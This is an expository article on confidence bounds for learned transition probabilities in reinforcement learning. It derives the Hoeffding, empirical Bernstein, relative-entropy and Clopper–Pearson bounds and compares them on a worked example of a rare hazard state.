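# Empirical Bernstein bounds on learned transition probabilities

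## Estimating transition probabilities by counting

An empirical Bernstein bound is a statistical guarantee on how far an average computed from data can lie from the true mean, and it is tighter when the data vary little. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error, researchers apply it to estimates of the probability that a given action in a given situation has a given result. The agent doesn't know this probability at first, so it tries the action many times, counts how often each result follows, and uses the observed share as its estimate. The size of the possible error in this estimate matters a lot when one of the possible results is a crash.

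### States, actions and unknown chances

The usual model of such a setting is the Markov decision process. A finite one has a finite set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a finite set of actions, and a probability distribution over the next state for every state–action pair (s, a). The transition probability p(s'|s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s', and for each pair these probabilities add up to 1. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a patient's health condition as an example of a state and the choice of medication as an example of an action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

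Each state–action pair also has a reward, a number whose total the agent tries to maximize. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. In the episodic version of the model, the agent starts afresh after every H steps. Each run of H steps is an episode, and H is the horizon. Chen and colleagues let the transition probabilities differ from step to step within an episode. The rest of this discussion follows the simpler convention that p(s'|s, a) is the same at every step, so all visits to a pair contribute to one estimate.

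An agent that knew every transition probability and every reward could work out the best policy without any trials. It would start at the last step and work backward, scoring each action by its immediate reward plus the average score of the next states, weighted by the transition probabilities. Theorists commonly assume that the agent knows the rewards, so it only has to learn the probabilities.

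In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, using a choice among several coins as an example. A player who knows each coin's bias will pick the one most likely to land heads, but may still lose because the toss is random. A player who doesn't know the biases can't tell which coin to pick. This second uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which confidence intervals measure. Observing more tosses reduces it but doesn't make each toss any less random.

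### The estimate as an average

Take one state–action pair and one possible next state s', and write p for p(s'|s, a). Suppose the agent tries the pair n times. Let Xᵢ be 1 if try number i ended in s' and 0 if it ended anywhere else. The mean of this indicator is p. Its square equals itself, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, so the mean of the square is p too, and the variance is

Var(Xᵢ) = p − p² = p(1 − p).

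The share of tries that ended in s' is then the sample average of the indicators, p̂ = (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n. If the tries are independent, their variances add up, and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/n.

The numerator, p(1 − p), is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, and falls toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1. At p = 0.01 it is 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of the maximum. For the same number of samples, counting therefore estimates the probability of a rare outcome much more accurately, in absolute terms, than the probability of an outcome that occurs half the time.

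Independence is easiest to picture when the learner has a simulator. Jamieson's *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model* uses a baseline in which the learner may query any state–action pair at will, and each query returns an independent draw of the next state. An agent that has to move through its environment has much less control. How often it reaches a pair depends on what happened earlier, so the visit count is random. For now, we assume that n is chosen before any data are collected.

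For example, an agent might face 100 states with 10 actions in each, which makes 1,000 state–action pairs and up to 100,000 transition probabilities. Its designer tolerates a failure probability of δ = 0.05. One state is a hazard. The agent has tried one pair 1,000 times and landed in the hazard 10 times, so p̂ = 0.01. If the true value is also 0.01, the standard deviation of p̂ is √(0.0099/1,000), or about 0.003, so another 1,000 tries would typically land in the hazard between 7 and 13 times.

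### What a confidence interval promises

The designer wants a confidence radius, which is a distance from p̂ within which the true p is claimed to lie. Together, p̂ and the radius form a confidence interval. The interval's failure probability δ is a property of the procedure that produces it. For any true p, the procedure applied to fresh data yields an interval that contains p with probability at least 1 − δ.

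The probability in that sentence concerns the data. Seldin (2026), in the textbook *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, points out that authors habitually write such results as if p were the uncertain quantity ("with probability 1 − δ, p is at most some value"), when the random quantity is the sample average. Once the agent has observed 10 hazards in 1,000 tries and computed, say, the interval from 0 to 0.053, nothing random remains, and the true p, a fixed number, either lies in that interval or doesn't.

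The 95% is the rate at which the procedure produces intervals that contain p, not the chance that p lies between 0 and 0.053. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) call confusing the two the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*. They illustrate it with a deliberately silly procedure for estimating the mean of a continuous population from two independent observations. If the first observation is larger, the procedure returns the whole number line, and otherwise it returns an empty interval. Half of all samples give an interval that contains the mean, so this is a valid 50% procedure, yet anyone who sees the interval knows whether it contains the mean. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, asked whether the stated probability still applies to an interval after it has been computed. Morey and colleagues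 quote him as answering "obviously in the negative".

The mistake is common even among experts. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology instructors, and found persistent misunderstandings in every group. Giving a probability for p itself requires a prior distribution, which is an assumption made beforehand about which values of p are likely. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that the resulting interval is a Bayesian credible interval. The same guide says that the 95% of an ordinary confidence interval describes how often such intervals contain the true value if all the assumptions behind the computation are correct.

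A confidence procedure limits how often an algorithm will go wrong over many runs. This guarantee is more useful to the designer of a learning agent, who chooses the algorithm before any data exist, than to a scientist reading one finished study. It is too weak to justify saying "this action is 95% certain to be safe" about a particular agent after a particular run.

### The Hoeffding bound

The simplest radius comes from an inequality of Wassily Hoeffding from 1963. For independent observations that lie between 0 and 1 and share the mean p,

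P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

The intuition is that an average strays far only if many independent draws err in the same direction, and the chance of such a conspiracy shrinks exponentially as n grows. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the Hoeffding radius,

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For observations with a range other than 1, the radius scales with the range. Jamieson stresses that the inequality requires no assumption about the distribution beyond that range.

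Any two of n, ε and δ determine the third. Kueffner and colleagues mention a coin that shows 400 heads in 1,000 tosses, from which one may conclude that its chance of heads probably lies between 0.3 and 0.5. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the Hoeffding inequality limits the failure probability of that conclusion to 2e⁻²⁰, about 4 in a billion, so the interval is very conservative. At δ = 0.05 the radius is 0.043 and the interval shrinks to roughly 0.36 to 0.44. Making δ ten times smaller adds only 2.3 to the logarithm in the formula, while halving the radius at the same δ takes four times as many tosses.

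Now the hazard. It has the same n and the same δ, so it gets the same radius:

√( ln(40) / 2,000 ) ≈ 0.043.

The radius of 0.043 was about a tenth of the estimate for the coin, but it is more than four times the hazard estimate of 0.01, so the lower end of the interval is negative. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) uses the same radius around the same ratio of counts and cuts the lower estimate off at zero, because a probability can't be negative. Here, that gives an interval from 0 to 0.053. With 10 hazards in 1,000 tries, this bound therefore can't rule out a hazard probability of practically zero or five times the observed rate.

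Suppose a safety rule forbids any action whose hazard chance might exceed 2%. The rule would forbid the action in the example, even though its estimated hazard chance is only 1%, because the upper end of the interval is above 0.02. To lower the upper end to 0.02, the agent would need a radius of 0.01, which takes about 18,400 tries. At one hazard per hundred tries, it would land in the hazard about 184 times before it could show that the action meets the rule.

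The proof of the inequality, which Seldin gives in full, shows why the bound is loose for rare events. It works with e^(λX) instead of X, for some λ > 0, because exponentials turn sums into products. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds t with probability at most its mean divided by t) then bounds the probability of a large deviation in terms of the mean of a product. Independence splits this mean into n factors, one for each observation. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8), and choosing λ = 4ε gives the final exponent, −2nε². The 8 comes from replacing a variance of the form q(1 − q), which appears in the exact calculation for a 0/1 variable, with its largest possible value, 1/4. This replacement makes little difference for a fair coin, but for an event with p near 0.01 it uses a variance about 25 times too large.

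The interval is more cautious than its nominal 5% failure rate requires. If p is 0.01, the interval fails only when the agent meets at least 53 hazards in 1,000 tries, compared with an expected 10. The chance of that is below one in a billion billion. Even at p = 1/2, where the bound is best suited, the interval fails in under 1% of samples. Chen and colleagues describe the Hoeffding inequality as often conservative, especially when the standard deviation is far below its worst case, as it is for a rare hazard.

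### Many intervals at once

The interval so far applies to a single transition. The example has up to 100,000 transitions, and a planner that uses the learned model relies on all of them together. If each interval may fail with probability 0.05, as many as 5,000 intervals could be false on average.

The standard remedy is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. For two events,

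P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ P(A) + P(B).

Adding the chances counts any overlap more than once, so the sum can overstate the chance that at least one event happens but never understate it. The events needn't be independent, which helps because the estimates for one state–action pair depend on each other, since a try that ends in one state did not end in another. The Hoeffding radius already contains a union bound. As Seldin notes, the 2 in ln(2/δ) is there because p̂ can err upward or downward, and each direction gets half of δ. For K intervals, Jamieson replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2K/δ), so the radius grows only as the square root of ln(2K/δ).

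Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from a stored set of past trials and a list of unsafe states. They estimate each transition probability, put a Hoeffding radius around it, and use a union bound so that the true process lies inside all the intervals at once with high probability. A filter then removes actions that could be too dangerous under the worst probabilities within the intervals. They chose the Hoeffding radius for its simplicity and acknowledge that other methods may give tighter intervals. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) likewise requires all the intervals to hold simultaneously and divides the failure probability among the transitions.

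A usable bound for a learning agent should therefore have a radius that shrinks when the variance is small. The agent doesn't know the variance either, but an empirical Bernstein bound lets it use an estimate from the same 1,000 tries. The guarantee must also cover all the model's transition probabilities at once, without making the individual intervals so wide that the gain from the small variance disappears.

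## The empirical Bernstein inequality and its proof

Hoeffding's proof uses the worst-case variance, 1/4. If the agent knew the true variance σ² of its observations, it could use that instead, as in the inequalities published by Sergei Bernstein in the 1920s and George Bennett in 1962. The empirical Bernstein inequality builds on these by using an estimated variance and widening the radius to allow for error in the estimate.

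### When the variance is known

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent observations between 0 and 1 with mean p and variance σ². When p is the probability of a hazard, the worrying error is to underestimate it, so the proof bounds the chance that p exceeds the estimate p̂ by ε or more. The shortfall of one observation, Z = p − X, has mean 0 and variance σ², and is at most 1.

As in Hoeffding's proof, the quantity to control is the mean of e^(λZ) for some λ > 0. The function (eˣ − 1 − x)/x² increases with x, and λZ is at most λ, so

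e^(λZ) ≤ 1 + λZ + (e^λ − 1 − λ)Z².

Taking the mean of both sides removes λZ and turns Z² into σ². Since 1 + y ≤ e^y for every y,

E[e^(λZ)] ≤ exp( σ²(e^λ − 1 − λ) ).

For small λ, e^λ − 1 − λ is close to λ²/2, so the right-hand side is close to e^(σ²λ²/2). This approximation equals e^(λ²/8), the factor in Hoeffding's proof, when σ² = 1/4, and is smaller when the variance is smaller.

Independence lets us multiply n such factors, and Markov's inequality then gives, for every λ > 0,

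P(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp( −n[λε − σ²(e^λ − 1 − λ)] ).

The best choice, λ = ln(1 + ε/σ²), yields Bennett's inequality. Unfortunately, no simple formula solves it for ε. Bernstein's form is slightly looser, but it does have such a formula. The power series of e^λ − 1 − λ is λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24 + …, and each term is at most λ/3 times the one before. Comparing it with a geometric series gives, for λ between 0 and 3,

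e^λ − 1 − λ ≤ λ² / (2(1 − λ/3)).

Now let δ be the failure probability and L = ln(1/δ). The chance of a deviation of ε is at most δ as soon as

ε = L/(nλ) + σ²λ/(2(1 − λ/3)).

Substituting t = λ/(1 − λ/3), so that 1/λ = 1/t + 1/3, separates the pieces:

ε = L/(nt) + σ²t/2 + L/(3n).

Only the first two terms depend on t. Their sum is smallest at t = √(2L/(nσ²)), where it equals √(2σ²L/n). With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

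p ≤ p̂ + √(2σ²L/n) + L/(3n).

The square-root term comes from the quadratic part of the exponential. It is the standard deviation of p̂, σ/√n, multiplied by √(2L), the same multiplier that a standard tail bound gives for a normal distribution. The term L/(3n) comes from the cubic and higher powers, and its factor of 3 comes from the ratio λ/3. This term appears because an observation with a small variance can still occasionally land far from its mean.

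The square-root term is 2σ times the one-sided Hoeffding radius, √(L/(2n)). The two are equal at σ² = 1/4, and for a hazard with p = 0.01 the term is about a fifth of the Hoeffding radius. If σ² is zero, the Bernstein radius is L/(3n), which shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

### Why the agent can't just plug in an estimate

Since σ² = p(1 − p) for a transition, an agent that knew the variance would practically know p already. An upper bound on σ² would be enough, but *Empirical Bernstein Stopping* (Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert, 2008) points out that useful bounds are rarely available in advance.

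Putting the sample variance straight into Bernstein's formula breaks the proof. The inequality above holds only for a λ chosen before any data arrive, and the best λ depends on σ². If σ² is a fixed number, λ can be fixed in advance, but a λ computed from the sample is random. In practice, the estimates of both p and the variance are too low when a sample happens to contain too few hazards, so the radius would be too small when the agent most needs a large one.

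Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, solved this with a separate guarantee for the variance. They define the sample variance through pairs of observations:

V = (1/(n(n − 1))) · Σ (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)², summed over all pairs i < j.

This equals the familiar Σ(Xᵢ − p̂)²/(n − 1). Two independent draws have a mean squared difference of 2σ², and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so V is right on average: E[V] = σ². Their Theorem 4 states that for n ≥ 2 independent observations between 0 and 1 with the same distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ,

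p ≤ p̂ + √( 2V ln(2/δ)/n ) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The agent can compute everything on the right-hand side from its own data.

### Bounding the true standard deviation

The proof first shows that V is rarely much too small. It uses a property called self-boundedness, which means that changing single observations can affect V a lot only if V is already large.

Let W = nV, and let Dₖ be the most by which W could fall if observation k alone took a different value. Only the pairs that contain observation k change, so

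Dₖ ≤ (1/(n − 1)) · Σⱼ (Xₖ − Xⱼ)² ≤ 1.

Maurer and Pontil also show that the squares of the Dₖ add up to at most W·n/(n − 1). For general data this takes a tedious algebraic lemma, but for 0/1 data we can check it by counting. Suppose m of the n tries ended in the hazard. Each of these differs from n − m others, so its Dₖ is at most (n − m)/(n − 1). Each of the remaining n − m differs from m others, so its Dₖ is at most m/(n − 1). The squares of these limits add up to nm(n − m)/(n − 1)², which equals W·n/(n − 1) because W is m(n − m)/(n − 1).

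With 10 hazards in 1,000 tries, W is about 9.9. Changing one of the hazard observations could lower W by at most 0.99, and changing one of the other 990 could lower it by at most 0.01. So W depends almost entirely on ten observations, which limits how much it can fluctuate.

A theorem that Maurer had proved in 2006 turns the two properties into a tail bound:

P(E[W] − W > t) ≤ exp( −t²(n − 1)/(2n·E[W]) ).

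The mean of W stands in the denominator of the exponent, so a small mean makes large shortfalls very unlikely. Substituting W = nV, E[W] = nσ² and t = ns gives

P(σ² − V > s) ≤ exp( −(n − 1)s²/(2σ²) ).

Set the right-hand side equal to δ, solve for s, and write r = √( ln(1/δ)/(2(n − 1)) ). With probability at least 1 − δ,

σ² − 2rσ ≤ V.

Adding r² to both sides completes the square, (σ − r)² ≤ V + r². The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, so σ − r ≤ √V + r, and

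σ ≤ √V + √( 2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1) ).

In Maurer and Pontil's proof, the allowance for error in the standard deviation σ shrinks like 1/√n, however small σ is. A cruder argument, given as an exercise in Seldin's textbook, applies Hoeffding's inequality to the squared differences within separate pairs of observations. Its allowance for σ shrinks only like n^(-1/4), so the final bound contains an extra term √2·(ln(2/δ)/n)^(3/4). At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 this term is 0.021, compared with 0.007 for the matching term in Maurer and Pontil's proof.

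### Where 7/3 comes from

The rest of the proof combines two statements, each of which may fail with probability δ/2. Let L = ln(2/δ) from here on. Bernstein's inequality gives

p ≤ p̂ + σ√(2L/n) + L/(3n),

and the bound on the standard deviation gives σ ≤ √V + √(2L/(n − 1)). By the union bound, both hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Inserting the second into the first produces the term √(2VL/n) and a product of two square roots,

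√(2L/(n − 1)) · √(2L/n) ≤ 2L/(n − 1).

The leftover term L/(3n) is at most L/(3(n − 1)). The coefficients add up to 2 + 1/3 = 7/3, and the theorem follows. The 1/3 comes from Bernstein's inequality, and the 2, which accounts for six sevenths of the last term, comes from estimating the variance.

Applying the theorem to 1 − X instead of X gives the bound in the other direction, with the same V. Giving each direction half of δ changes the logarithm to ln(4/δ). *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a large study of how to report the accuracy of medical imaging software, uses this two-sided interval:

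p̂ ± [ √( 2V ln(4/δ)/n ) + 7 ln(4/δ)/(3(n − 1)) ].

The 4 in ln(4/δ) is slightly larger than necessary. Both directions need the same upper limit on σ, so the proof only has to rule out three events: p̂ too high, p̂ too low, and V too small. Splitting δ equally among them gives ln(3/δ), which lowers the logarithm from 4.38 to 4.09 at δ = 0.05.

Maurer and Pontil also prove the one-sided bound for independent observations with different distributions, where it applies to the average of their means. Differences between the means increase V, so V tends to overestimate the average variance. This makes the bound looser, but it remains valid.

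### Bandits, stopping rules and the name

The first inequality of this type came out of work on bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among several slot machines ("arms") with unknown average payoffs. A common strategy is to play the arm with the highest upper confidence limit. Peter Auer and colleagues had found in experiments that such a strategy did better when its radius used the observed variance, but they had no theory to explain it. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2007), in *Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments*, supplied one. For n independent payoffs between 0 and b, with sample average X̄ and mean μ, they proved that for any x > 0, with probability at least 1 − 3e⁻ˣ,

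|X̄ − μ| ≤ √(2V′x/n) + 3bx/n.

Here V′ is the sample variance with denominator n instead of n − 1. Setting x = ln(3/δ) makes the failure probability δ.

Their algorithm, UCB-V, uses a radius of this form. Let Δ be the gap between an arm's average payoff and that of the best arm. For the older Hoeffding-based strategy, the known bound on expected regret (the total payoff lost by not always playing the best arm) grew in proportion to b²/Δ for each inferior arm, times the logarithm of the number of plays. Audibert and colleagues replaced b²/Δ with σ²/Δ + 2b. An inferior arm with steady payoffs therefore adds much less regret, because a few plays are enough to show that it is inferior. A journal version, *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits*, followed in 2009.

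The proof mattered because the earlier experimental formula can fail badly. In *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010), Audibert describes a game of n plays in which the best arm gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and every other arm always gives 1/2 − n^(−1/6). The expected regret of the experimental formula then grows at least as fast as n^(1/7), which eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. UCB-V also has a weakness, shared with the Hoeffding-based strategy. If the best arm's first few rewards are low, the algorithm may rarely choose that arm for a very long time, so a regret far above average is more likely than one would expect from the logarithmic average.

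Mnih and colleagues gave the inequality its name. They studied when one can stop sampling and still be confident that an estimate is within, say, 10% of the true mean. Their algorithm EBStop computes an empirical Bernstein interval after every observation, with failure probabilities that add up to at most δ, and stops once the interval is narrow enough. For a 0/1 variable with a small mean p and a relative error ε, the number of samples it needs grows roughly like 1/(ε²p), compared with 1/(ε²p²) for a rule based on Hoeffding's inequality. At p = 0.01 the difference is a factor of about 100. In their simulations with means from 0.99 down to 0.01, the rules that used the variance needed roughly 1/p times fewer samples. At intermediate means, where the variance is largest, plain EBStop needed slightly more samples than an improved Hoeffding rule that checks less often whether to stop.

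Maurer and Pontil took the name from the stopping rules and reduced the constant in the last term from 3 to 7/3. They intended the inequality for choosing among prediction rules instead. When two rules make equally few errors on the training data, their method selects the one whose errors vary less, because its true error rate is known more precisely.

### Later improvements

Most later work improves the constants. Seldin reports a 2013 result by Gao and Zhou that the last denominator can be 3n instead of 3(n − 1) when n is at least 5. In *An Engineered Empirical Bernstein Bound*, Burgess, Chapman and Scott derived a tighter bound and showed that it improves bandit algorithms' performance. The "unexpected Bernstein" inequality, which Seldin also covers, uses the sample averages of X and X² directly, without a separate variance step. Its best λ depends on the data, so users have to choose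 λ from a grid fixed in advance and take a union bound over the grid, which loosens the result.

Wang and Ramdas, in *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024), call an empirical Bernstein bound sharp if its leading term matches that of Bernstein's inequality with σ² known for large n, constants included. Theorem 4 as stated is not sharp, because it has ln(2/δ) where Bernstein's inequality has ln(1/δ). At δ = 0.05, this makes its leading term 11% larger than Bernstein's, however much data the agent collects.

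Splitting δ evenly between the statements about the mean and the variance causes this defect. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2025), in *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, note that a carefully designed split removes it. For instance, one can assign δ/ln n to the variance statement and the rest to the mean statement. This makes the logarithm in the variance statement larger, but that logarithm appears only in the term that shrinks roughly like 1/n.

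Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas mainly improve the bound on the variance. How much V differs from σ² depends on the variance of (X − p)². Maurer and Pontil in effect replace that variance with its upper limit σ², whereas the newer method estimates it from the data. In 100 simulated samples from each of three continuous distributions, the new intervals for the standard deviation were narrower throughout. The observations need not be independent as long as their mean and variance given the past stay constant, so the method suits data that arrive one at a time.

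For a 0/1 variable, the variance of (X − p)² is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)². At p = 1/2 this is zero, so the older argument is very loose there. For a rare hazard with p = 0.01, it is 0.0095, barely below σ² = 0.0099, so estimating it gains almost nothing. Even then, the new method roughly halves the allowance for σ when n is large, because the older proof loses a factor of two when it takes square roots. That would reduce the 2 in 2 + 1/3 to about 1.

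Other recent work, including Chugg and Ramdas's *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025), makes the bound hold at every sample size at once. *Intrinsic-dimension empirical Bernstein inequalities for bounded self-adjoint operators* (2026) still builds on the 2009 version because its form is simple and easy to interpret.

### The bound for a transition probability

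For a transition, every observation is 0 or 1, and V depends only on the counts. If m of n tries ended in state s', then m(n − m) pairs differ, each by exactly 1. Dividing by n(n − 1) and writing m = np̂ gives

V = n p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The factor n in V cancels the n under the square root, so the two-sided radius is

√( 2p̂(1 − p̂)L/(n − 1) ) + 7L/(3(n − 1)), with L = ln(4/δ).

For the hazard with p̂ = 0.01, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the first term is 0.0093 and the second is 0.0102. The radius is 0.0196, less than half the Hoeffding radius of 0.043, and the interval runs from 0 to about 0.03. The 2007 bound of Audibert and colleagues gives a radius of 0.0213.

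The second term is larger here, even though it shrinks faster with n. At this δ, the two terms are equal when the agent has seen about 12 hazards. With fewer hazards, the radius depends mostly on the number of tries and only weakly on the variance.

Seldin says that estimating the variance loosens the bound relatively little overall, which is true with plenty of data. If the agent had tried the action 100,000 times and still observed a share of 1%, its radius would be 19% larger than with a known variance of 0.0099. With 1,000 tries, estimating the variance doubles the known-variance radius of 0.0098.

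For 0/1 data, an agent could avoid some of this loss by substituting p(1 − p) for σ² in Bernstein's inequality and solving for p, without a separate bound on the variance. This substitution doesn't work for the general theorem, which also covers quantities whose variance isn't determined by their mean, such as the value of the next state.

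## Comparing bounds for one transition probability

After 10 hazards in 1,000 tries, the empirical Bernstein interval has an upper limit of 0.030 and the Hoeffding interval 0.053. Both methods work for any bounded quantity, but here each try either ends in the hazard or doesn't. Methods that use this fact give smaller upper limits from the same data. The figures below assume that the designer fixed the number of tries beforehand. Unless stated otherwise, they are for two-sided intervals with δ = 0.05, where each side fails with probability at most 0.025.

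### Solving Bernstein's inequality for p

The variance of a 0/1 variable is p(1 − p), so Bernstein's inequality contains only one unknown. With L = ln(2/δ), it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

|p − p̂| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L/n) + L/(3n).

The confidence interval consists of every p that satisfies this inequality, so no separate estimate of the variance is necessary.

Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, build their set of plausible models this way, for an agent whose rewards depend on what it did earlier. They find the endpoints by bisection, which means halving a search range again and again. There is also a formula, because squaring turns the inequality into a quadratic one. Write ℓ for L/n and a for p̂ + ℓ/3. The upper limit is

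( a + ℓ + √(ℓ² + 2ℓa(1 − a)) ) / (1 + 2ℓ).

For the hazard, L is 3.689, ℓ is 0.00369 and a is 0.01123, which gives an upper limit of 0.0245. As a check, the square-root term of the inequality at p = 0.0245 is 0.0133 and the last term is 0.0012. They add up to 0.0145, which is the distance from p̂ = 0.01 to the upper limit.

In the empirical Bernstein radius, the same two terms are 0.0093 and 0.0102. The square-root term is smaller because it uses the observed variance, whereas the solved version uses the larger variance at p = 0.0245. But the last term is much larger because it has to account for the risk that the observed variance is too low. Kueffner and colleagues use the slightly smaller logarithm ln(3/δ) in their empirical Bernstein interval, which lowers its upper limit only from 0.0296 to 0.0286.

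*What Are the Odds?* (2024), a study of estimating transition probabilities in Markov decision processes, advises against Bennett's inequality because the variance is unknown. It proves that substituting the largest possible variance, 1/4, always gives a wider interval than Hoeffding's. This result is correct, but the paper does not consider solving the inequality for the transition probability p.

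### The relative-entropy bound

The proofs of Hoeffding and Bernstein both replace the exponential factor for each observation with something simpler and larger. For a 0/1 variable this replacement is unnecessary, since the mean of e^(−λX) is exactly 1 − p + pe^(−λ). For any q below p, Markov's inequality gives

P(p̂ ≤ q) ≤ [ e^(λq) (1 − p + pe^(−λ)) ]ⁿ.

The best λ satisfies e^(−λ) = q(1 − p)/(p(1 − q)). Inserting it gives

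P(p̂ ≤ q) ≤ exp(−n·kl(q‖p)), where kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The quantity kl(q‖p) is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between two 0/1 variables with means q and p. It is zero when q = p and grows as they move apart. The inequality is also known as a Chernoff bound. The resulting upper limit is the largest p for which

kl(p̂‖p) ≤ ln(2/δ)/n.

This has no closed-form solution for p, but Seldin notes that a binary search works because kl is convex in p. For the hazard, the right-hand side is 0.00369. The kl is 0.00364 at p = 0.0210 and 0.00370 at p = 0.0211, so the limit is about 0.021.

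Since this method keeps the exact factor, its interval is never wider than Hoeffding's or the one from solving Bernstein's inequality. Seldin also derives simpler bounds from it. Replacing kl(p̂‖p) with the smaller quantity 2(p − p̂)² (Pinsker's inequality) brings back the Hoeffding radius. A refined version of the same inequality gives

p ≤ p̂ + √(2p̂L/n) + 2L/n.

This is as easy to write down as the empirical Bernstein bound and requires no sample variance, and for the hazard it gives 0.026.

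### The Clopper–Pearson interval

In 1934, Clopper and Pearson computed limits directly from the binomial distribution, without exponentials. If k of n tries ended in the hazard, their upper limit is the p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer hazards is δ/2, and their lower limit is the p at which the chance of seeing k or more is δ/2. For 10 hazards in 1,000 tries and δ = 0.05, the upper limit is 0.0183. At that hazard probability, an agent would see about 18 hazards on average, and 10 or fewer in only 2.5% of samples.

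The guarantee follows almost directly from the definition. The upper limit lies below the true p only if the observed count is so low that the probability of a count that low or lower, under the true p, is less than δ/2. All such counts together have probability less than δ/2, so the upper limit lies below p with probability at most δ/2. The same argument works for the lower limit.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) gives both limits as quantiles of the Beta distribution, which statistical software can compute directly. The lower limit is the δ/2 quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), and the upper limit is the 1 − δ/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). *What Are the Odds?* notes that the interval's coverage is higher than 1 − δ for many values of p, although people often call the interval "exact". The coverage is higher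 because the count can only be a whole number.

The table compares the five methods. Its last column shows roughly how many tries each method needs before the upper limit falls to 0.02, if 1% of tries keep ending in the hazard.

| Method | Upper limit, 10 hazards in 1,000 tries | Tries needed for a limit of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.053 | 18,400 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.030 | 2,500 |
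| Bernstein solved for p | 0.025 | 1,700 |
| Relative entropy | 0.021 | 1,200 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.018 | 800 |

The rule forbids any action whose hazard chance might exceed 2%, so only Clopper–Pearson would permit the action after 1,000 tries. But the designer has to choose the method before seeing the data, because picking whichever interval allows the action would void the guarantee.

Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein both give a lower limit of zero here, while Clopper–Pearson gives 0.0048, so ten observed hazards are enough to show that the hazard is real and not extremely rare.

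The gain from using the binomial distribution directly, instead of relative entropy, is not negligible in this example, although Seldin describes it as minor. At p = 0.0211, the true chance of seeing 10 or fewer hazards is about 0.6%, while the Chernoff bound shows only that it is at most 2.5%. As a result, the agent needs about 400 more tries with the Chernoff bound and encounters about four more hazards.

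### Intervals without a guarantee

The Wald interval, p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which appears in most introductory textbooks, is shorter still and puts the hazard's upper limit at 0.016. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages become approximately normal as n grows, so it has no guarantee at any particular n. Budde and colleagues tried the same kind of interval on a model in which a large reward arrives with a small probability. After 500 simulated runs, the nominal 95% interval contained the true mean only about 39% of the time. An event with a probability of one in 1,000 also has about a 39% chance of occurring at least once in 500 runs. If it never occurs, the sample variance is zero and the interval shrinks to a single, incorrect value.

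*What Are the Odds?* lists the Wilson score interval with continuity correction as valid for every p. Budde and colleagues later classed it as unsound, because its coverage falls slightly short at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1. Clopper–Pearson is therefore the safer choice for a rare hazard, where p is close to 0.

### When the empirical Bernstein bound beats Hoeffding

How the empirical Bernstein bound compares with Hoeffding's depends on both p̂ and n. The table gives confidence radii at δ = 0.05, and its last column gives the share p̂ below which empirical Bernstein is narrower. (By symmetry, it is also narrower when p̂ is that close to 1.)

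| Tries | Hoeffding | Emp. Bernstein, p̂ = 0.01 | Emp. Bernstein, p̂ = 0.5 | Narrower below p̂ = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.133 | 0.252 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.020 | 0.057 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.0136 | 0.0040 | 0.0158 | 0.24 |
| 100,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0010 | 0.0048 | 0.28 |

With 100 tries, the empirical Bernstein bound is narrower than the Hoeffding bound only if the outcome occurred at most once, and then only slightly. With fewer than 59 tries it is always wider, because the term 7 ln(4/δ)/(3(n − 1)) alone exceeds the Hoeffding radius. With 100,000 tries and p̂ = 0.01, it is about four times narrower.

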